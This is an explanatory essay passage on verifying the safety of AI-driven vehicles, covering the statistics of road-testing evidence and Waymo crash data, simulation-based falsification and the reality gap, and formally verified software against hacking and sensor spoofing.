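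There is evidence that such failures coincide. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem hard. Two neural networks trained on similar images could likewise share a weakness.

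Redundancy can still make a system safer, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can use it to prove an extremely low failure rate by experiment.

### What prior belief can add

Engineers judge a new aircraft by how its makers designed it and how similar designs have performed, as well as by its test hours. Bayesian statistics can combine that background knowledge with the test results. An assessor starts with a prior, meaning what they believe before the test, and updates it as results come in.

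In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how much confidence a failure-free run can justify. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a failure-free run of any length gives only an even chance of another run as long. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. In one of their examples, an assessor who ends up convinced that the system meets this requirement must have started with a 46% belief that it would last a million hours, so the test raised that belief by only four percentage points.

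A small chance that a strong safety claim is wrong can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong. Long operation without surprises gradually removes that doubt.

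For driverless cars, whose targets are less extreme, prior belief can shorten the test considerably. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver." The method then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the car. Being 90% sure reduces the required 275 million failure-free miles to 69 million, while being only 10% sure raises them to 476 million.

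A 90% belief in a hundredfold improvement is a strong belief to hold before a road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that stops the car without using machine learning, which engineers could verify by established methods. In that case, the 206-million-mile reduction in road testing depends on the work done on the backup.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not fixed, as some readers of the 1993 argument had thought. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt then shifts from the length of the test to whether the test equipment and the rule for judging each result are correct.

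### Miles that are not independent

The formula treats each mile as an independent trial, but miles driven on the same snowy day have a lot in common. Suppose a fleet covers 275 million miles in a city that has 50 snowy days, and all the cars respond to each day's snow in much the same way. The fleet then has, in effect, only 50 trials of snow. If no failures occur on those days, the formula supports only the claim that snow causes a failure on fewer than 6% of snowy days.

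Failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of isolated failures.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from coarse failure records, even when they try to treat those records cautiously. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows or overrules a car's planned move. It makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would hide this difference.

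### What an update does to the evidence

Retraining a neural network can change its output on any image, so engineers cannot assume that an update leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested.

Even the largest fleets would struggle to meet that standard. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its total had passed 270 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the company would have to leave its software unchanged for some 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version, without fixing any faults it found in that time.

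Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of that evidence an assessor could keep. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% certain needs 19 million, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million.

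The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version was extremely safe, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. After a certain point, a longer record for the old version increases the number of new miles required, because the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs becomes a nearly perfect old version and an update that made it less safe. Under this method, a company gains more from good evidence about what an update changed than from a very long record before the update.

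Moving to a new place or season raises the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors tend to keep all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replaced about 120 summer ones. A company expanding from a dry city to a snowy one could not start with that confidence, so its old record would help less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates for later work.

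### What Waymo's miles have settled

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its safety data from Waymo cover about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

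| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 (3.8 per million miles) | 185 (0.7) | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 (1.6) | 78 (0.3) | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 (0.21) | 3 (0.01) | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts, not error in the human benchmark. The benchmark is inexact, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If it overstated human injury crashes by 50%, Waymo would still have had 73% fewer.

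Earlier studies found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A later journal paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's summary of that paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

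*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer, better-equipped cars explain very little of the difference.

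The injury data are strong enough to settle the comparison on the roads where Waymo has driven. They also show that serious injuries and deaths, combined, are much rarer.

Waymo's 271 million miles are too few on their own to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At US national rates, human drivers would have been involved in about three or four deaths over that distance, though the rate on these particular streets may differ. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the formula would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate in 2013. The combined category contains only about three crashes, too few to estimate a death rate. It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths, since a car that avoids most serious injuries probably avoids many fatal crashes too, but there are not yet enough miles to test that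 assumption.

The result also applies only to particular places. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

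A cumulative total is also slow to reveal a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 5 million miles, it would add three or four crashes to the 185, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo could notice the change by examining recent crashes separately, but with so few of them, it might take a while to distinguish a real change from bad luck.

### Concentrating on the dangerous miles

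Most miles are uneventful, so engineers learn little from them about how a car handles danger. Accelerated testing skips these miles. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and engineers want to show that the car crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases. By the formula, they need 3,000 cut-ins without a crash. The car would have to drive 300 million miles on the road to meet that many, but engineers can stage them one after another on a track or in a simulator.

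To turn the result into a rate per mile, they multiply the chance of a crash in each situation by how often the situation occurs. A more general version of the method, called importance sampling, makes dangerous events more frequent in the test and gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If a test makes cut-ins 1,000 times as common as on real roads, each crash they cause counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have used such methods to test complete driving systems.

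Butler and Finelli had already found that systems that rarely have to act need much less testing time. They calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, instead of more than a million, if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. They thought this would seldom help with real-time control, because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second. Accelerated testing avoids this problem by treating a car's emergency response as a system that acts only occasionally.

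The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often each dangerous situation occurs. If cut-ins are three times as common as engineers think, the crash rate from cut-ins is three times their estimate. A danger that nobody included adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs. Salako and Muhammad cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which argues that scenario-based testing needs firmer rules for when to stop and for estimating the remaining risk.

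Developers can also start with a few cars and add more only as safe driving justifies it, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that Salako and Muhammad describe. Under the equal-plausibility prior from Littlewood and Strigini's work, after 190 million miles without a death, there is a 95% chance that the next 10 million will also pass without one. Expansion on that basis would be slow, but it would limit the number of people exposed while the company knows least about the car.

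### Safety engineering and fleet-wide failures

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, thinks developers expect too much from tests of any kind. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports that he told a conference in June 2026 there was "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". He said that developers also need safety engineering, and that anyone building such systems should understand functional safety, cybersecurity, machine learning and how people interact with computers.

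Waymo's record is consistent with Koopman's argument. Crash statistics measure how safe the cars have been, but not how much of that safety came from testing and how much from the design. His argument doesn't weaken the injury figures either, since a large reduction in injuries is real whatever produced it. It matters most for dangers that have had little chance to appear in the figures.

The crash rate per mile can miss the risk of a failure that hits the whole fleet at once. Suppose a software fault has a one in 20 chance each year of making 100 cars crash on the same afternoon. It causes an average of five crashes a year, but in 19 years out of 20 it causes none and has no effect on the crash rate. Some fleet-wide failures may not appear in crash figures even after they happen, as when driverless taxis stopped en masse in San Francisco and Wuhan.

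Jones's 100,000 cars shorten the test only for failures that strike each car separately, because each car adds its own trials. When a faulty update or a lost data link affects every car, the whole fleet counts as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once in ten years, a company would have to run its fleet for 30 years without one, however many cars it had. A larger fleet would also put more cars at risk in each event.

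## Can simulation stand in for the physical world?

A simulator can produce dangerous situations in an afternoon that a fleet would take years to encounter on the road, and a search program can find the worst of them automatically. The results are evidence about a real car only if the simulated sensors, tyres and people behave enough like real ones. Researchers have worked hard to make simulators more realistic, but they have rarely checked whether a test that passes in simulation also passes in reality.

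### How a search finds failures

Engineers call this search falsification. They start by writing the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The rule "always keep more than 5 m away" becomes

□[0,T] (d(t) − 5 > 0),

where d(t) is the distance in metres to the car ahead and □[0,T] means "at every moment from 0 to T". Each run then gets a score, called its robustness, which for this rule is the smallest margin the car ever had:

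ρ = min (d(t) − 5), taken over all t from 0 to T.

A score of 3 means the car always had at least 3 metres to spare. A negative score means it broke the rule.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 18 metres apart, when the one in front brakes. The car behind reacts after half a second and then slows by 8 metres per second squared. The score is the smallest gap between the cars minus a required 5 metres, so a negative score is a failure. If the front car also brakes at 8, the gap shrinks to 8 metres and the score is 3. If it brakes at 9, the score is 0.2, and at 10 it is −2. The drop from 3 to 0.2 suggests that harder braking is worth trying, whereas a pass/fail test would report only two passes.

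More complicated rules can also be scored with a single number. The score for an "eventually" rule is the largest margin over time instead of the smallest, and the score for two rules joined by "and" is the lower of their two scores. An optimiser tries some random inputs, then concentrates on variations of those that scored lowest, until it finds a negative score or reaches its limit on simulations. This doesn't require knowing how the controller works internally, so the controller can be a neural network or a formula.

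When the search finds a negative score, engineers can replay and study the input that produced it. Reaching the search limit without finding one shows much less, because the search relies on the score falling as inputs get closer to a failure. If a network misreads lorries of only one shade, the score may stay at 3 for every other shade, giving the optimiser no indication of which shade to try next.

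### AI controllers under search

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built a public benchmark of nine simulated systems from seven industries, including cruise control, automatic parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing and an engine's fuel control. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained neural networks by trial and error to replace it.

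On 100 random inputs, the conventional controllers followed the main safety rule at least as well as the AI controllers in seven of the nine systems. The AI controllers did better in the steam condenser and the water tank, where the conventional controllers overshot their targets. The AI controllers did worse at parking and in the wind turbine, which have several outputs or requirements to balance.

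Song and colleagues then ran two widely used search tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search methods each. Every method had 30 attempts at each controller, with a budget of 300 simulations per attempt. At least one method broke the safety rule in eight of the nine conventional controllers, but in only 11 of the 23 AI controllers. These are some of the results, as successful attempts out of 30:

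| Controller | Breach, Nelder–Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, AI (trained with TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, AI (trained with PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, conventional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Wind turbine, AI (trained with PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

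Song and colleagues conclude that existing search methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. As in the experiment by Yusuf and Gaaloul, the AI controllers may instead have had fewer failures to find. Comparing the four search methods helps a little to tell these explanations apart, because when one method breaks a controller and another finds nothing in 30 attempts, the second has missed a failure. Among controllers that at least one method broke, this happened in 9 of 44 pairings of controller and method for AI controllers and 4 of 32 for conventional ones. The difference fits Song and colleagues' conclusion, but it is small and cannot explain why no method broke the other 12 AI controllers, some of which may simply be good controllers.

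For anyone reading a test report, the failures a tool misses matter more than how the tools compare. An engineer who ran only S-TaLiRo on the AI fuel controller would have seen no failures in 60 attempts, even though Breach's Nelder–Mead method found one in every attempt, after about seven simulations.

The benchmark also shows that two controllers can behave worse together than apart. When Song and colleagues switched at random between the conventional and AI fuel controllers once a second, CMA-ES found a violation of the rule in all 30 attempts, although it had never found one with the conventional controller alone. No method found a violation in a version that averaged the two controllers' commands.

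More recent work tries to use limited simulation time better. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, trains a fast model to predict a test's score along with a margin of error. If the whole predicted range is above zero, the program records a pass without running the simulator. If the range includes zero, it runs the simulator. This concentrates simulator runs near the boundary between passing and failing, but a wrong prediction can cause a failing test to be recorded as a pass without being simulated.

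### Where simulated and real runs part

The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. Near a threshold, even a small gap can change whether the system passes. In the braking example, the score falls from 3 to 1 if the real computer takes 0.1 seconds longer than the simulated one. If worn tyres also limit braking to 7 metres per second squared, the car breaks the rule.

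Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) named lighting, shadows, reflections and material properties among the things that are costly or difficult to reproduce. They also said that they sometimes have to compress a network to fit a vehicle's on-board computer, and that they then test it in simulation again. They judge whether a simulator is good enough by its purpose, so one that is adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a camera network.

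Simulating people introduces further error, which realistic images do not reduce. A simulated pedestrian follows a script or a statistical model, while a real one may hesitate when the car slows, which makes the car hesitate too.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the work focused on making scenes, traffic and sensor data realistic. Ninety-nine studies left steering, braking and vehicle motion out of their set-ups, and only two modelled the timing of the computing hardware. Many studies judged success by how closely simulated sensor data resembled real data, but according to the review, a more realistic image can leave the car's behaviour unchanged. Only eight of the 235 studies reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

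### The same tests on a real car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests in simulation and on a small physical car. The car drove around indoor tracks and had to avoid obstacles. Either a neural network steered it from camera images, or a modular system located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

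Besides the real car and a full simulation, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved around the track but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and software inserted virtual objects into their output. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

| Driving system and task | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
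|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
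| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The full simulation matched the real car in three of the six rows, where nothing failed. It reproduced none of the real car's seven failures, and all five of its own failures came on a task that the real car completed every time. An engineer relying on the simulation would have missed two real problems and wasted time on one that did not exist.

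Most of the problems came from the sensors. The camera network failed on the bend whenever it received simulated images, even when a real car was carrying out its commands. When Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the modular system's depth sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the system passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight on the real car.

The simulated car's motion was also wrong. Its left turns were 45% too tight but its right turns only 14% too tight, perhaps because whoever tuned the simulator had used right turns. These errors did not change the verdict in the bypass test, which supports the engineers' view that a simulator can be good enough for testing a planner but still give misleading results about perception.

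Mixed reality matched the real car's failure count in every row. It is a promising compromise for testing dangerous situations, since the car cannot damage a virtual obstacle or injure a virtual pedestrian. But it loses much of simulation's appeal because it needs a real car, a real space and accurate tracking, and runs no faster than real time.

The experiment had only three to eight runs in each cell, and the car moved at about walking pace or slower. Better simulators for full-size cars may do better. Too few studies report pass/fail results to reliably estimate what share of simulated verdicts transfers to full-size cars.

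### Simulators that disagree with themselves

In some simulators, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests did this, depending on how it defined a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a study in which about a third of scenarios in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, were potentially inconsistent. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including physics calculations, image rendering, and programs that run at the same time and finish in varying order.

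Inconsistent results are especially harmful to an automated search. Suppose random variation moves the score by up to half a metre, and a scenario's usual margin is 0.3 metres. A search that runs hundreds of similar scenarios and keeps the lowest score will probably report a violation of about 0.2 metres, which may disappear when an engineer replays it. The search can just as easily miss a real failure. A scenario that fails one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, and engineers would have to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

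The 2022 study discarded its inconsistent tests. Doing so keeps a dataset consistent but can remove the most useful cases, because tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe are the most likely to pass on one run and fail on another. Some variation also reflects how the real system behaves. The modular system on the real car failed the bend test in four runs out of eight, with the obstacles in the same places each time. A simulator that always returned the same verdict would have misrepresented that system. Engineers need a simulator whose results vary about as much as real ones do, and for the same reasons.

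Another remedy is to run a test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that a verdict on which two simulators agree is less likely to be an artifact of either one. But simulators can share errors, just as separately written programs can, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical results.

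### Generated worlds

Developers used to build simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. A learned world model generates them instead, producing the next moment of sensor data from what has happened so far and what the car does. Waymo (2026) announced such a model in February. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D scenes, and produces camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

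Engineers can generate a scene by describing it, rearrange the road and the traffic, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what the car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. Engineers can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

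A recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had gone ahead. The model can simulate this, but the result depends on how the generated drivers respond. If they brake more readily than real drivers, going ahead will look safer than it is. Waymo says its model remains realistic on new routes where reconstructions from recordings break down visually. Testing the car's perception requires realistic images, but they do not show that a real driver would have braked.

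The announcement gives no figures on how often a pass or failure in a generated scene matched the outcome on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues, citing Waymo's model, list what such a comparison should check, including how other road users react and whether the different sensors agree with each other. They add that the test data must be separate from the data used to train the simulator. One such test would start the model from the opening seconds of real near misses that were not in its training data and count how often it produced a near miss. Scenes that only a world model can supply, such as an encounter with a tornado or an elephant, are the hardest to check because there may be no real drive to compare them with.

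### Can a simulator contain a surprise?

Critics argue that testing in simulation is circular, because a simulator contains only the interactions its makers knew about. A car that passes has therefore been shown to be safe only against dangers someone had already thought of.

The argument is too strong as it stands, because people can write down a system's rules without knowing all their consequences. Simulation is good at finding combinations of known elements that cause failures. Engineers wrote every equation in Song and colleagues' nine systems, and the search still found inputs that made eight of the conventional controllers fail.

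More testing in a simulator cannot reveal a danger if the simulator leaves out its cause. In the small-car experiment, the simulator copied the floor and lane markings of the unfamiliar room, and the camera network passed all three runs. On the real car it failed all three, probably because of the room's cluttered background, which the simulator lacked.

World models loosen this restriction. Waymo says that Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos lets engineers explore situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant on the road. However, someone still has to request each situation, and the model has to infer what an elephant looks like to a lidar sensor from videos that contain no lidar data.

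Crash reports are another source of material for simulations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAFE, which uses AI models to turn written accident reports and road sketches into simulated scenarios. Simulator designers don't have to imagine the interactions in these scenarios, but the system can add them only after a real crash has occurred.

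Defenders of simulation also reply that engineers can validate a simulator against field data. UN guidelines for testing automated vehicles recommend that developers compare virtual and physical tests and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions they compared. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, checks a manufacturer's simulation with physical tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues accept this as support for a limited assessment that does not show whether the car's perception is robust.

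A simulator may not even need to be accurate, provided it ranks risks correctly. If it always overstates the margin by 2 metres, it can still show which situations are the most dangerous. The review cites a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates to exploit this. In the technique's textbook form, engineers run some tests both physically and in simulation, run many more in simulation only, and estimate the average real score as

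R + β(S_all − S_paired).

R is the average score in the physical tests, S_paired is the average simulated score on those same tests, S_all is the average over the whole simulated set, and β is a scaling factor. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because only the difference between the two simulated averages enters the estimate. The variance is about 1 − c² times what the physical tests alone would give, where c is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 paired tests give about the same precision as 526 physical tests alone, but with a correlation of 0.3 they match only about 110.

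So the ranking has to be good, and engineers have to measure how good it is. The ranking was reversed in the small-car experiment. In the full simulation, the camera network did worst on the bend and was safe in the unfamiliar room, but the real car passed on the bend and failed in the room. The simulation also rated the modular system safer than the camera network on the bend, but the modular system failed there in reality, so anyone using the simulation to choose between the two would have chosen the wrong one.

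Paired tests would at least have revealed this. Their physical results can show that a simulator is wrong, which is the best answer to the charge of circularity. But they can show this only for the kinds of situation they cover, and they are less useful for rare failures, since 100 physical tests may contain none. Comparing robustness scores helps because every run has a margin even when nothing goes wrong, although a simulator can predict ordinary margins well and still miss the unusual event that removes them.

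### Knowing what counts as a failure

Even with a perfect simulator, engineers need a rule for judging the results. Zheng and colleagues call the difficulty of writing that rule the "specification bottleneck". Safety requirements rarely come as complete formulas, so engineers have to piece them together from regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. In one of the paper's examples, "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone states the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment.

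The 5-metre rule has this problem. Five metres is far too close at motorway speed, yet the search would report a failure when a car stops safely 4 metres behind another at a traffic light. Making the distance depend on speed fixes both cases, but the search would still report a failure when another driver cuts in and closes the gap, which is not the fault of the car behind. The engineer could allow that car a second or two to restore the gap. Song and colleagues included a rule of this kind for their cruise control, with a limit of one second. Signal temporal logic can express that limit, but deciding whether it is right requires judgement about driving.

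Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. A car can obey a rule about keeping its distance by never moving, so Song and colleagues required the car to reach at least 1 metre per second at some point. Requirements can conflict with each other, as when the only way to keep clear of a cyclist is to cross a solid line. Zheng and colleagues list detecting and resolving such conflicts among the open problems.

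AI models can help to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, which translates traffic regulations from ordinary language into a restricted notation and checks the result before building test scenarios from it. Such checks catch badly formed rules more easily than wrong ones, because a formula can be valid logic and still omit an exception in the regulation. Zheng and colleagues therefore want people to review the rules and engineers to revise them when tests or operation reveal conditions nobody had considered.

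The rule is also harder to apply outside a simulator. A simulator provides the exact distance between two cars at every moment, but on the indoor track, Lambertenghi and colleagues needed four motion-capture cameras to get comparable measurements. A car on a public road usually has only its own sensors, so if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead, its log may not show that it broke the rule.

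## Does securing the software and network make the physical system safe?

Test results apply only to the software that engineers tested. An attacker who gets in through the network can replace that software or send it false commands. Engineers can block many of these attacks, and in some cases can prove mathematically that they have. But a false signal or a misleading sign can still reach the machine through its sensors.

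### The best case for hardening

In the 2010s, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but can carry two pilots. The software they proved correct was conventional rather than learned from data, but an AI-driven vehicle needs the same protection from intruders.

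*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA began by hiring a red team of professional hackers and giving them six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, shut out its operator and took control. They could also have crashed the Little Bird helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

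The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of new code. The red team again had six weeks and full access to the code, but this time could not break in remotely.

In the next, harder test, the researchers divided the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight plan, into two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, and the other ran camera software on Linux, which nobody had verified. They gave the red team full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight, even when it attacked while the quadcopter was in the air.

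In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that nobody has hacked the system since, and that hackers tried and failed to hack the quadcopter at the DEF CON security conference in August 2021. Gernot (2021) described the DEF CON event on a developers' mailing list.

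On their own, these failed attacks would be weak evidence, just as a few million miles without a death are. They show only that these testers did not find a way in during the time they had. The National Academies warn that the quality of such tests too often depends on the tester's skill and luck. HACMS is more convincing than an ordinary test because its researchers also had a proof that explained why the attacks failed.

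### What the proofs covered

The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can reach. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its computer-checked proof has about 480,000. The proof shows that seL4 always behaves as specified. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no program can gain more access than the designers' policy allows or change data that the policy protects, so the researchers did not need to predict what the red team would run inside the Linux partition.

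They designed the mission computer to enforce four properties:

- Only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
- Nothing else on the mission computer can send the flight computer messages.
- The cryptographic keys stay secret.
- The camera software cannot influence the flight.

For the first version of the quadcopter, they also proved that the software discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. The second guarantee sets no deadline, so it would still hold if the aircraft were five seconds from a hill and took ten seconds to respond to a command to climb. Researchers have separately calculated worst-case timings for the seL4 kernel, but the kernel is only one source of delay in an aircraft.

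The HACMS guarantees also assume that attackers have no physical access to the vehicle and that its hardware works correctly, and they do not cover radio jamming. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from seL4's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remains informal.

Fisher and colleagues use the compiler CompCert to show what happens when a proof rests on a wrong assumption. CompCert translates source code into machine instructions, and its developer proved that its translations were correct. Random testing still found bugs, both in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model that the proof took for granted. The same tests found kinds of errors in every other compiler that they did not find in CompCert's verified core after six processor-years.

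Proving that software does what it should and nothing else rules out hacking only under the proof's assumptions, though DARPA says such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it". *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens drones built with the HACMS approach as well as drones that rely only on run-time monitoring.

A limit that matters more for AI is that an attacker confined to the camera partition can still send false data to the mission software, even though they cannot take over the helicopter. The software checks the data it receives, but it can reject malformed or impossible data much more easily than data that is false but plausible. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that its method works when the way the parts are connected is enough to enforce a property, and is less useful when the property depends on large components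 behaving correctly. The neural network that recognises pedestrians in a driverless car is such a component.

### False readings with valid signatures

An attacker may be able to make a sensor, such as a camera, report a wrong number without touching its software. A sensor turns light, sound, radio waves or motion into a voltage, which electronics turn into a number. If a false physical signal produces the voltage, the number is already wrong when the software receives it. Security measures can then work as intended and still leave the number wrong. Encryption keeps it secret, a digital signature shows which device sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, and access control lets it in because the device is authorised.

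The final HACMS vehicles had a geofence, a verified program that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor an infected camera could take the helicopter outside its zone. But a geofence relies on the aircraft's reported position, which can be wrong. If the boundary is 1,000 metres east of the base and a false satellite signal makes the aircraft appear 300 metres too far west, the geofence will turn it back at 1,300 metres, even though the program is working exactly as proved. Lidar is vulnerable in a similar way because it calculates distances from whatever light comes back to it.

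Researchers have produced false readings in many kinds of sensor. Accelerometers, for example, measure changes in motion and help determine when a car's airbag should fire. Kevin Fu's group at the University of Michigan used sound to control the output of accelerometers in smartphones. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* reports that the US government issued a public alert about the findings. It also quotes Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who considered the risk from that technique low but the broader problem a big one, because devices tend to use readings from their built-in sensors without checking them.

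In other experiments, interference stopped pacemakers from delivering pacing shocks, hid real obstacles from a Tesla's sensors and made it detect obstacles that were not there. One temperature display showed −1,409 °F, which is far below absolute zero. A simple range check would have rejected that reading but accepted a false reading of room temperature. Most of these results concern a single sensor, so, as with the stickers on stop signs, they don't show what a whole vehicle would do.

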